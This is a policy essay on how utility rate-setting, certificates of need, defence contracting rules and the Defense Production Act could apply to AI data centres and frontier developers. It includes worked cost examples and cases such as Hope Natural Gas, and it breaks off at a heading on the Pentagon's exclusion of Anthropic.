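The EU's Data Act controls what cloud providers may charge customers for leaving, but lets them set their other prices. American utility commissions decide what an electricity or gas company may charge for the service itself, and often whether it may build a new plant. A commission could apply both powers to data centres fairly directly. AI models would be harder to regulate this way, because much of their cost is research and a new model may lead the market for only a few months.

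### How a commission works out a price

The traditional American method is cost-of-service regulation, which lets a utility recover its costs and earn a return on its investment. The total it may collect from customers in a year is its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating cost includes fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its expected life. The rate base is the capital the company has invested but not yet recovered through depreciation. The price is the revenue requirement divided by expected sales.

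The commission settles these figures in a rate case, a hearing in which the utility presents its costs and consumer groups can dispute them. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, explain that fuel and labour costs are fairly easy to check. The return that shareholders need is much harder to check because nobody can observe it directly.

In a hypothetical example that leaves out taxes, a company runs a data centre with 500,000 AI chips. The chips, with their servers and networking, cost $25 billion, or $50,000 each, and the company writes them off over five years. The buildings and power equipment cost $15 billion and last 20 years. Running the site costs $1.5 billion a year, and the commission allows a 9 per cent return. If customers use the chips 80 per cent of the time, the company sells about 3.5 billion chip-hours a year.

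| First-year cost | Calculation | Total | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | Given | $1.50 billion | $0.43 |
| Depreciation of chips | $25 billion ÷ 5 | $5.00 billion | $1.43 |
| Depreciation of buildings and power | $15 billion ÷ 20 | $0.75 billion | $0.21 |
| Return | 9% × $40 billion | $3.60 billion | $1.03 |
| Revenue requirement | | $10.85 billion | $3.10 |

The price depends heavily on how long the commission expects the chips to last. If it expects three years instead of five, the first-year price rises to about $4.05. Weak demand also raises the price, because with a five-year life but only 60 per cent use, the company must charge about $4.13 per chip-hour to collect the same revenue. The formula therefore raises prices when machines are idle, whereas an ordinary business would probably cut them.

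The rate base shrinks as the company recovers its investment, so the price falls to about $2.95 in the second year and $2.51 in the fifth. That decline may be too slow. If a competitor with newer chips can do the same work for $2, customers will leave and the company will not collect its allowed revenue. An electric utility usually has an exclusive territory, so its customers cannot switch to a competitor. A commission regulating a cloud company would have to either let the company lose money or protect it from cheaper rivals.

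### What counts as a fair return

The leading case on fair returns is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope to cut its gas rates by at least $3.6 million a year. It calculated a rate base of $33.7 million from what Hope had spent on its interstate property, less depreciation and with some smaller adjustments. A 6.5 per cent return on that base was $2.19 million a year, while Hope was earning at least $5.8 million. Hope wanted a return of at least 8 per cent on $66 million, a figure based on what it would cost to rebuild its property.

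The Court upheld the commission's order. It held that judges should review the result of a rate order, not the formula behind it. It said investors should get a return similar to that on other investments with similar risks, and high enough for the company to keep its credit and attract capital. But the Court repeated that regulation does not guarantee a profit.

It rejected market value as a starting point because the reasoning would be circular. A company's value depends on its expected earnings, which depend on the rates the commission is about to set. An AI company therefore could not justify high prices by pointing to its share price.

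The similar-risk standard could still make AI computing expensive. The commission described Hope as a seasoned business with protected markets, which made a low return reasonable. Investors in AI chips face more uncertainty and might want a return of 15 per cent. In the data-centre example, that return would add $2.4 billion to the first year's revenue requirement and raise the price from $3.10 to $3.78.

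### Why regulated companies may build too much

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, argued that a limit on a monopoly's rate of return leads it to produce inefficiently. Let R be its revenue, L its labour, w the wage, K its capital, r what the capital costs and s the return that the commission allows. The company's profit is R − wL − rK, and the commission requires that R − wL be no more than sK. When the company reaches that limit:

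profit = (s − r)K

If capital costs 7 per cent and the commission allows 9, the company earns two cents of extra profit on every dollar of capital and nothing extra on wages. Maximising profit under the limit gives the point at which the company stops adding capital:

revenue from the last unit of capital = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the company would gain if the commission let it earn one more dollar. The right-hand side is less than r, so the company keeps buying capital even when additional capital is no longer worth its cost.

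Suppose the data-centre company needs more output. It could pay engineers $400 million a year to make its software more efficient, or get the same output by spending $2 billion on extra chips. In their first year the chips cost $400 million in depreciation and $140 million in financing, so the engineers are cheaper. But the company only recovers the engineers' pay from customers, with no profit, while its shareholders earn $40 million above the cost of capital on the chips. If the company buys the chips, customers pay $580 million instead of $400 million.

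The commission would make matters worse if it lowered the allowed return to the cost of capital, as City, University of London's teaching note *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explains. The company would then earn the same whatever it did, so it would have no reason to keep costs down. Audits help, and so do delays between rate cases, because a company waiting for a price increase bears its own higher costs in the meantime.

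Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company may expand into other regulated markets at a loss and drive out lower-cost rivals. This could happen in AI if a commission set one overall return for a company's cloud and model businesses. The company could underprice its models and recover the loss from cloud customers, as long as the extra capital counted towards its rate base.

For decades economists had only weak evidence that utilities overbuild. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis provide stronger evidence from four decades of American gas and electricity rate cases. They estimate that when the allowed return on shareholders' money is one percentage point higher, a utility owns 3 to 4 per cent more capital. By their estimate, excessive returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year, within a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of that comes from the higher return itself, with relatively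 little from overbuilding. They also found that allowed returns rise quickly when interest rates go up but come down slowly when rates fall, partly because utilities choose when to ask for a new rate case.

Commissions try to prevent overbuilding by counting only plant that is "used and useful" when they set prices. *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant, 2024) found that this can lead a utility to keep running an expensive coal plant just to show that the plant is still useful. In the paper's model, fitted to American data from 2006 to 2017, cheap natural gas suddenly makes coal uncompetitive, and after thirty years a company that minimised costs would have retired 71 per cent more coal capacity than the regulated utility. Marginal Revolution's *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026) notes that rules against building useless plants can lead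 utilities to keep obsolete ones. AI chips become obsolete much faster than coal plants, so the same rule might encourage data centre operators to use scarce electricity on old chips.

### What happened when power plants had to compete

Between 1996 and 2000, 23 states and the District of Columbia passed laws to replace cost-of-service regulation of power plants with competition. The other states did not, so economists can compare the two groups.

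*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) used annual records of large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999 to measure how each plant's use of staff, fuel and other inputs changed over time, after allowing for its output. It compared investor-owned plants in the restructuring states with two control groups: investor-owned plants elsewhere, and plants owned by governments or cooperatives.

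Plants facing competition cut staff by about 3 per cent and non-fuel expenses by about 5 per cent relative to investor-owned plants in other states, and by about 6 and 12 per cent relative to public and cooperative plants. The study found no measurable saving in fuel. The smaller estimates may be too low, since utilities in other states may also have cut costs because they expected competition. The larger estimates depend on how well public plants, which were smaller and newer on average, show what would have happened without the reforms.

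The evidence from nuclear power is stronger. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sold the electricity at market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance improved by 10 per cent, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service. The data, described in NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), follow individual reactors over 40 years. A regulated utility could usually pass the cost of an outage on to its customers, but an independent owner lost the revenue. A few experienced companies also bought many of the reactors, so better incentives may not explain the whole gain. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the finding that selling reactors raised their output.

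The economist Steve Cicala (2015), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, matched deregulated power plants with similar plants whose regulation had not changed. The price of coal fell by 12 per cent at the deregulated plants, while the price of gas showed no relative drop. Those plants were also more likely to switch to low-sulphur coal than to install expensive pollution equipment, as Averch and Johnson's theory would predict. His *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in U.S. Electricity Generation* estimated that using markets to decide which plants run saved about $3 billion a year in production costs.

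Deregulation's effect on prices is less certain than its effect on costs. *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (MacKay and Mercadal, 2022) found that sellers' markups grew by more than their costs fell, so consumers paid more. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports a counterargument from the economist Jim Bushnell that, excluding California, price increases in restructured states look much like those in states that kept regulated utilities.

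These studies give a rough idea of how cost-of-service regulation might affect the example data centre. A 5 per cent rise in operating costs would add only about two cents to the price per chip-hour, but producing 10 per cent fewer chip-hours because managers took longer over repairs would add 34 cents. Neither figure includes the effect of slower innovation, which could matter more in AI than in a fairly mature business like running power plants.

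### Price caps

A price cap is the main alternative to cost-of-service regulation. The regulator sets a starting price and adjusts it each year by inflation minus X, the productivity gain it expects. With inflation at 3 per cent and X at 5, the price has to fall by 2 per cent. A company that cuts its costs faster than expected keeps the difference until the next review, usually several years later. Buying unnecessary chips doesn't raise the cap, so the company has less reason to overbuild.

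The incentive to cut costs weakens as a review approaches, because the regulator will probably look at the company's costs again before setting a new cap. A company can also save money by letting quality slip. Fabrizio and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Christopher Knittel of the incentive schemes that American states used for power plants before restructuring. Schemes that rewarded plant performance or lower fuel costs were associated with efficiency gains of 1 to 2 per cent, but price caps and rate freezes were generally associated with no significant gain or with a loss.

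A regulator would have great difficulty deciding how large an annual price cut to require of AI developers. On the OECD's index, model prices roughly halved every year between January 2024 and April 2026. If a regulator had required a 20 per cent cut each year, the cap would have ended the period at about three times the market price and had no effect. Requiring prices to halve every year would have roughly matched the market, but if progress then slowed, developers might have to sell at a loss.

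A regulator would have to decide what to cap. A cap on the price per token would let a developer serve a smaller model at the old price, or train its model to give longer answers. A cap on the price per completed task would be closer to what customers want, but a legal memo and a software repair are very different tasks, and both vary in difficulty.

### The rate base of a frontier model

A commission setting prices could use invoices to work out what a data centre's land and machines cost. To price a frontier model, it would have to decide which development costs customers should pay for, since these include research, many small experiments and some failed training runs as well as the final successful one.

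The *Hope* case offers a partial precedent for handling research costs. Before 1923, Hope had charged $12.6 million in well-drilling costs to operating expenses. It later asked to include them in its rate base, but the commission refused, reasoning that customers would pay for the same wells twice. The Supreme Court upheld the overall rate order without ruling on the exclusion itself. The commission did allow $600,000 a year for exploration and development as a current expense. A failed training run is a little like a dry well, since a developer cannot know beforehand which attempts will succeed. By analogy, a commission could let a developer recover reasonable research spending either as an expense in the year it occurs or as an investment spread over the model's life, but not both.

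The choice would greatly affect the price. In the earlier example, a developer spends $10 billion on a model lasting one year and sells a billion units of work, each costing $40 to run. With a 9 per cent return, the regulated price would be $50.90. If the commission accepted only the $2 billion cost of the final training run, the price would be $42.18 and the developer would lose most of its investment. A developer that expected this would take fewer risks. But if the commission accepted the cost of every experiment, customers would pay for research that outsiders could not easily judge.

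Costs also vary between developers, so one that trained a model wastefully would get a higher regulated price than a rival that trained an equally good model for less. In a competitive market, the wasteful developer could not charge that price anyway, so calculating it would be pointless.

Gas regulators had a similar problem setting rates for many separate producers. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in the *Permian Basin* cases of 1968, the Federal Power Commission struggled to examine each producer's costs. In 1960 it began setting maximum prices for whole producing areas instead. An AI regulator could likewise set one price ceiling for all models of similar ability. This would require much less accounting and reward efficient developers, but the regulator would need to keep revising its measure of ability as models improved.

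### Whether high prices are the problem

Narechania and Sitaraman include rate regulation among their tools for governing AI. But while several developers compete and prices keep falling, it is hard to identify an overcharge that a general price control would correct.

A falling price can still be too high if costs are falling faster. Price data alone cannot rule that out, so a reasonable first step would be to require the largest cloud companies and developers to report their costs confidentially to a regulator. That would be much cheaper than running full rate cases and show whether profit margins were growing.

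Limited price controls might make sense sooner than broad ones. The Data Act's limit on switching charges is one example. Another would be a control on what a cloud company charges for computing power when it also competes with its customers, since an equal-price rule alone would not protect them. A regulator could investigate that price after a complaint without regulating the rest of the market. Broader controls would be easier to justify if prices stopped falling while costs continued to drop.

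### Permission to build

Many utilities must obtain a certificate of need, also called a certificate of public convenience and necessity, before they can build a plant or pipeline. The applicant typically forecasts demand, estimates the cost and explains why cheaper alternatives would not work. The regulator can approve the project, reject it or attach conditions. State commissions also review utilities' long-term plans for building and retiring plants, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues describe.

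These certificates mainly protect customers who have no other supplier. If a regulated utility builds a power plant that nobody needs, the cost may go into the rate base, and customers will pay for it over decades. The owners of an unregulated data centre bear the loss themselves if demand falls short. Requiring a certificate for data centres would make more sense if the government guaranteed their returns, or if other electricity customers had to pay for power plants built to supply the data centres.

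A certificate rule can also keep out competitors. The original Natural Gas Act, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hope*, required a certificate when a company wanted to build into a market that another company already served. In AI, Amazon or Microsoft could oppose a newcomer's data centre by arguing that existing capacity was sufficient. Demand for computing power is hard to forecast, so a commission would struggle to tell whether they were right. Each hearing would also delay construction, and the resulting scarcity would benefit companies that already have chips.

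Some people would welcome the delay because it would slow AI. A legislature could require certificates for data centres above a certain size, limit how many the commission may grant each year, or make approval depend on safety conditions. This would be easier to enforce than a limit on research, because a large data centre is difficult to hide. But a commission that judged only economic need would approve a dangerous project that had enough customers. Developers could also build in another state or country, get more from their existing chips, or rent capacity from someone who already had it. To slow AI, the rule would have to cover a wide area and have an explicit purpose beyond judging economic need.

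States already have some of this power because they regulate electric utilities. If a utility must build a power plant to supply a data centre, the state's utility commission can refuse to approve the plant or require the data centre to cover its cost. That can delay a project even where no law regulates AI construction. A developer with its own generators may be able to avoid the commission's oversight, depending on state law.

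Local voters have also begun to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes are evidence of local resistance to construction, but not of support for slowing AI in general, since residents can reject a local data centre and still use chatbots that run elsewhere.

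A state or national certificate might not strengthen that resistance. Since 1947, a company with a federal certificate for a gas pipeline has been able to go to court to take the land it needs from unwilling owners. If Congress copied that model for data centres, a certificate could help a developer build in a town that had voted against the project.

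## What does defence-industry regulation demand of private firms?

Most American rules for arms makers come with a contract, whereas a utility has to obey its commission even if the government never buys anything from it. In return for defence work, a company accepts secrecy, audits and limits on its foreign owners. The main exception to this is the Defense Production Act, whose priority orders bind a company even if it never wanted military business. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that the leading AI developers will stay privately owned under a similar mix of security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

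### Clearances and foreign investors

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. It can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then vets the company, its top executive, its security officer and usually the chair of its board. A cloud provider that wants secret work also needs separate, approved data centres and cleared staff to run them. A frontier developer would need clearances for the people who install and maintain its model on a classified network, but not necessarily for those who trained it.

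Defence security rules protect the government's secrets, which may not include a company's most valuable ones. Foreign spies might want an AI model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) more than anything the military has told the developer. But unless the government classifies the weights or covers them in a contract, a security clearance does little to protect the copies on the developer's commercial systems.

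The agency also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company falls into this category if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information, even if the foreign interest has never used that power. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign interest has.

| Investor's position | Usual remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
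| Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board formally denies the investor access to classified information and certifies this every year |
| Can appoint a director but lacks control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared, independent American joins the board |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | Independent directors outnumber the investor's, and the most sensitive secrets may need extra approval |
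| Controls the company and gives up its say in running it | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans with no ties to the investor vote its shares |

Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in leading American AI developers. If a Gulf fund owned 8 per cent of a developer and had no right to a board seat, a board resolution would normally be enough. If the fund later gained a seat, the developer would need a security control agreement. If it owned 60 per cent, it would probably have to accept a special security agreement or a proxy board. Under a proxy board, the fund would keep its share of the profits and its vote on a few major decisions, such as selling the company, but would have no say in ordinary business. A state-owned fund would face a further obstacle, because the Defense Department generally needs a waiver to give work involving the most sensitive secrets to a company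 that a foreign government controls.

The review covers more than share ownership. On the disclosure form, firms must also report foreign loans, directors and contracts, as well as revenue if at least 5 per cent comes from a single foreign source or at least 30 per cent from all foreign sources combined. A developer with no Gulf shareholders might therefore have to explain a large contract to supply a Gulf government with AI.

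A company can also put its classified work in a cleared subsidiary and formally exclude the parent from that work. This would suit a developer that only runs a finished model for the military. The arrangement would be harder if the government wanted classified training runs, because the subsidiary would need its own researchers and chips.

### Priority orders and allocations

Taxpayers for Common Sense lists seven powers in the original Defense Production Act. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Only Titles I, III and VII remain, so the government cannot use the Act to seize a data centre or cap the price of a model.

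Title I covers priority orders, which a company must normally accept and which are rated either DO or DX. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Procedures* (2026), DO orders take preference over unrated orders, and DX orders over both. The Defense Department reserves DX for its most urgent programmes. It has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so most are routine.

A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to the suppliers it needs to fill the order. A cloud provider with a rated order could therefore get network equipment or transformers sooner. Wilfully disobeying a rated order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is too small to matter much to a cloud company, but the prison term would probably deter its executives.

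Title I also covers allocation, in which the government directs how companies use materials, services or facilities. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), an official could order companies to reserve capacity for future rated orders, start or stop an activity, or limit how much of a resource they devote to one use. The Code of Federal Regulations requires every allocation order to describe the action in detail and give start and end dates. The Commerce Department could, for example, tell all large cloud providers to hold back 10 per cent of their AI chips for six months.

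Before using some of these powers, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions for using Title I in general. But the text of the Defense Production Act requires them for controls on a material's general distribution in the marketplace, so an allocation covering all cloud providers would probably need them, while a single rated order would not.

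Congress has also widened the definition of "national defense" over the years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes. The term now covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a rated order for computing power would not have to come from the armed forces.

### Finance and voluntary agreements

Under Title III, the government can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to increase the supply of things it considers essential to defence. These are incentives rather than commands, since companies can decline them. The Trump administration has used Title III widely. In October 2026 it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

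That would cover only about 0.4 per cent of the $40 billion data centre in the earlier rate-setting example. The Act's fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year, and a purchase or subsidy programme above $50 million normally requires an act of Congress. Title III could do more for smaller projects that relieve bottlenecks, such as a factory that makes transformers or packages chips. Title III funding could also become much larger, as the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

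In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a wartime mobilisation law has become a way for presidents of both parties to subsidise favoured industries. The objection applies well to AI, because a power plant for a data centre could qualify as energy production, and nothing in Title III would require the data centre's owner to serve competitors in return.

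Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or defence preparedness. President Trump made such a finding in June 2026, after the war with Iran had run down American munitions stocks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Government officials then approve and supervise a voluntary agreement among the companies. A participant sued or prosecuted under antitrust law can argue in its defence that it was carrying out the agreement, but this defence fails if the company's purpose was to break antitrust law.

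AI developers could use such an agreement to share details of attacks on their models, or to lend one another computing power after a large outage. A joint promise to delay dangerous models might also qualify if the government considered it necessary for national defence. But meetings under the agreement would also give developers a chance to discuss prices or customers, so the Act requires officials to attend and keep records.

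### When the Act expires

Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026. The stopgap spending law in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date from 30 September, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that it became law on 2 September.

The Act also lapsed in autumn 2025. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts but could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Act's protection from lawsuits and its section on voluntary agreements do not expire with the rest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains.

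A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would allow priority orders only during a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government had formally declared. This limit may be weaker than it sounds, because presidents routinely keep dozens of national emergencies in force.

### A top-rated order for 20,000 chips

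Suppose a cloud provider's cluster of 100,000 AI chips is fully booked with unrated work when it receives a DX order for 20,000 chips for 60 days. The provider cannot refuse the order on the grounds that its chips are in use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling*, a rated order comes first even if the company has to divert items it is already processing for another customer.

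In this example, two military contractors already have rated orders for 20,000 of the chips. The other 80,000 serve unrated work, including that of the provider's own model team, so the new order should take chips from that group. The rules don't determine which unrated users lose chips, so the provider could cut them all by a quarter or protect its own team by cutting the others more.

| User | Rating | Chips before | Equal cuts | Provider protects its own team |
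|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile contractor | DX | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Army contractor | DO | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Provider's model team | None | 30,000 | 22,500 | 30,000 |
| Large AI developer | None | 40,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| AI startup | None | 10,000 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| New government order | DX | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The government pays for what it uses, at no more than the provider would charge for a comparable unrated order. At $4 per chip-hour, the 60 days would cost $115.2 million. If the provider takes chips only from its customers, its revenue stays the same and only they fall behind. Cutting its own team's share equally would bring in $43.2 million more, because the government would be paying for chips the team had been using, but the team would lose a quarter of its computing power for two months. A provider racing its customers to release a model might decide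 the extra money was not worth it. The equal-access rule in Ramzanali's cloud bill would address this problem because it treats a provider's own businesses as customers.

The displaced customers bear much of the cost. Suppose the large developer had planned a 60-day training run on its 40,000 chips. With equal cuts, the run would take 75 days if speed is proportional to the number of chips. The developer could instead rent 10,000 chips elsewhere, but at $6 per chip-hour it would spend $28.8 million more than planned.

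It probably could not recover that money from the provider. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over late deliveries of jets during the Vietnam War and won about $24.5 million from a jury, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976. It held that the protection could cover military priorities that officials had requested informally. The AI customers would have a better case if the provider took more of their chips than the order required. They might also argue that their losses came from the provider's decision to spare its own team. They could probably get back anything they had paid for computing time they never received.

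Suing the government would be difficult too. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a profitable steel contract because the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so it owed the buyer no compensation.

Section 707 does not require the government to reimburse the provider for claims arising from work it ordered. Two chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders paid to settle claims by Vietnam veterans, then sought to recover the cost from the government. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996.

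### Whether the Act reaches training and terms of use

Renting out chips is an ordinary commercial service, so a priority order for it would probably be valid. The same is true of an order for faster access to a model that a developer already sells. The legal dispute is over whether the government could order a developer to train a new model, or to supply an existing one without its usual restrictions on use.

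The government would first cite the statute, which allows the president to require any company "capable" of filling an order to accept it. A developer that has trained one frontier model can probably train a variant. Officials could add that terms of use are just contract terms, and that a supplier should not be able to avoid a defence order by writing a restriction into them.

Developers would point out that the regulation lets a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regularly established terms of sale. A model without its safeguards is arguably a different product, and a published usage policy looks like a regular term of sale. A developer would have a weaker case if it already sold the military a version with looser terms. Developers could also argue that forcing them to retrain a model to produce material they object to would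 be compelled speech, in violation of the First Amendment.

The developers have the stronger case under the present regulation, but the Commerce Department could try to amend it. It would then be harder to say whether the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial priorities, gives the government power over a product's design. The Act's history gives some support to both sides. Congress has repeatedly widened the purposes for which presidents may use it, but Title I still mainly concerns which orders a company must fill first.

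A company may also reject a rated order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has not sold any in the past two years. A developer that owns its data centres and has never rented out its chips could therefore refuse an order for computing power. Officials might try an allocation order instead, but they would need a stronger justification if that order controlled the wider market.

### Prices, audits and dividends

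The government is often the only buyer of a weapon, so there may be no market price to check an offer against. For this reason, the government bases many prices on the contractor's costs. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it pays the allowable costs plus a fee that both sides agree at the start. By law, the fee cannot exceed 10 per cent of estimated costs for most work, or 15 per cent for research and development.

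Suppose the government agrees to reimburse a developer's costs for building a military model, estimated at $100 million, and to pay a fixed $8 million fee. If the work costs $130 million, the government pays $138 million, so the developer earns no extra fee from the overrun but doesn't lose money on it either. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the developer would lose $22 million. Suppliers can lose a lot of money on fixed-price contracts when the technology is uncertain. Boeing has recorded more than $7 billion in losses on the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft that it agreed to develop at a largely fixed price.

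On large contracts awarded without competition, the supplier must give the government its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. Government auditors can examine the supplier's books, and the government can recover any price increase caused by bad data. This process resembles a utility rate case, except that it covers one contract with one customer.

Firms that sell commercial products and services to the government do not have to provide certified cost data. Most AI developers could use this exemption when they sell the military roughly the same model that they sell to banks or law firms. The exemption makes sense when competition keeps the commercial price down, as it currently does for AI models. A model built specially for intelligence work would have no comparable market price, so the government would have a better reason to ask for cost data.

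Smaller purchases can also escape scrutiny. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, an aircraft-parts company that was the only maker of many of them. The inspector general found excess profits totalling $16.1 million on 46 of the parts. Contracting officers had broadly followed the rules, but most of the purchases were too small to require certified cost data. TransDigm later repaid the money.

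An executive order of 7 January 2026 extended the government's reach from contractors' prices to their use of profits. It directed the defence secretary to identify contractors that were performing poorly or investing too little in production while buying back shares or paying dividends. Each would have 15 days to submit a board-approved improvement plan. If the plan was inadequate, the secretary could use contract remedies or the Defense Production Act. The order also called for new contracts to ban buybacks and dividends during periods of poor performance, and to link executives' bonuses to delivery and production instead of short-term financial results.

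A contract clause that restricts shareholder payouts after late delivery could push an arms maker to build factories, though the company would not have to spend the retained money on useful capacity. The clause would be poorly suited to Microsoft, which returns tens of billions of dollars to shareholders every year and could have those payments put at risk by a late delivery on one military cloud contract. Microsoft would probably insist on leaving the clause out or turn the work down.

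### From 51 prime contractors to five

The industry has become concentrated despite these controls. In 1993, with the Cold War over, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives that the budget could no longer support all their companies. The Defense Department encouraged mergers and helped pay for the restructuring. In 2022, the department reported that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors (those that contract directly with the government for major systems) had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. Makers of tactical missiles had fallen from 13 to three, and makers of fixed-wing military aircraft from eight to three.

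The US Department of Defense warned in a 2022 report that mergers had left it dependent on a few suppliers for important weapons, with less competition on price and innovation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2023 that the department assessed only about 40 of an estimated 400 defence mergers a year.

Sentinel, the new American nuclear missile, shows how dependence on one supplier can develop. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, one of only two American makers of large solid rocket motors. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the purchase on condition that Northrop supply motors to its competitors without discrimination, an equal-access rule much like those now proposed for AI. Boeing, Northrop's only rival for the Sentinel contract, withdrew from the competition the following year, complaining that the purchase had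 given Northrop an unfair advantage. Northrop won the contract as the sole bidder.

By July 2024 the estimated cost of Sentinel had risen by 81 per cent, to about $141 billion. GAO reported in 2025 that the estimates for the major weapons programmes it tracked had risen by about $49 billion in a year, mostly because of Sentinel. The lack of competition may not have caused the overrun, since the Defense Department attributed most of it to the launch sites and their communications, which the original plan had badly underestimated. Sentinel is better evidence that an equal-access duty may fail to keep a rival in the market.

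AI carries a similar risk. Clearances take time and special accounting systems cost money, so officials find it easier to return to companies that already have both. If the government came to depend on two or three cleared developers, it might hesitate to punish them or let them fail.

### Where a single buyer has power

Arms makers accept these demands because they have few other customers. Lockheed Martin got 73 per cent of its 2024 sales from the US government and about 1 per cent from American commercial customers. Most of the rest came from foreign governments, and those sales require US approval. The US government also pays for much of the research and decides what a weapon must do. Lockheed can bargain over a particular contract, but it could hardly stop selling to the US government altogether.

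Cloud providers are in a much stronger position. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, worth at most $9 billion over more than five years, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Synergy, the four companies earned about $109 billion from cloud services in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A frontier developer with mostly commercial revenue can also refuse defence work. If it earned $20 billion a year, including $200 million from defence, and military terms drove away just 2 per cent of its other business, it would lose nearly $400 million in sales to keep $200 million. The Defense Department often buys from such companies through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. These agreements attract suppliers that would refuse a traditional contract, but the department gives up many of the controls that let the government govern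 arms makers.

Officials have other sources of influence. The Cairo Review points out that AI developers need the government's help with chips, power, construction permits and access to foreign markets. A developer that can do without military revenue may still need electricity for its next data centre or a licence to export its technology.

A rated order also applies regardless of how much a company sells to the government, so it is the most powerful of these tools against a commercial firm. It is better suited to obtaining chips than new research. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a developer to deliver a service but not its researchers to stay.

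## What happened when the US government used security powers on AI developers?

Two American presidents used security powers on AI developers between 2023 and 2026. The Biden administration demanded information about large training runs. The Trump administration cancelled that demand, but later shut one developer out of defence work and used export controls to take that developer's newest models off the market. It also reached an agreement with the industry that no court can enforce. These episodes test whether the government can control commercial AI companies the way it controls arms makers, which depend on its contracts.

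### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act's power to collect information from industry, which officials had mostly used to survey defence suppliers. It covered companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

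Developers did not need permission to train or release anything, but critics objected that Congress had granted the power to study defence supply, not to continuously supervise products sold mostly to civilians. The government could answer that it cannot judge a threat to national defence without knowing what the models can do. The order ended before any court decided whether the power could be used this way.

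In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, recounts that President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 and called the reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices".

The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump removed it without Congress, and a later president could restore it just as quickly, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. California's reporting duties are harder to remove because a new governor would need the legislature to repeal them.

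### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

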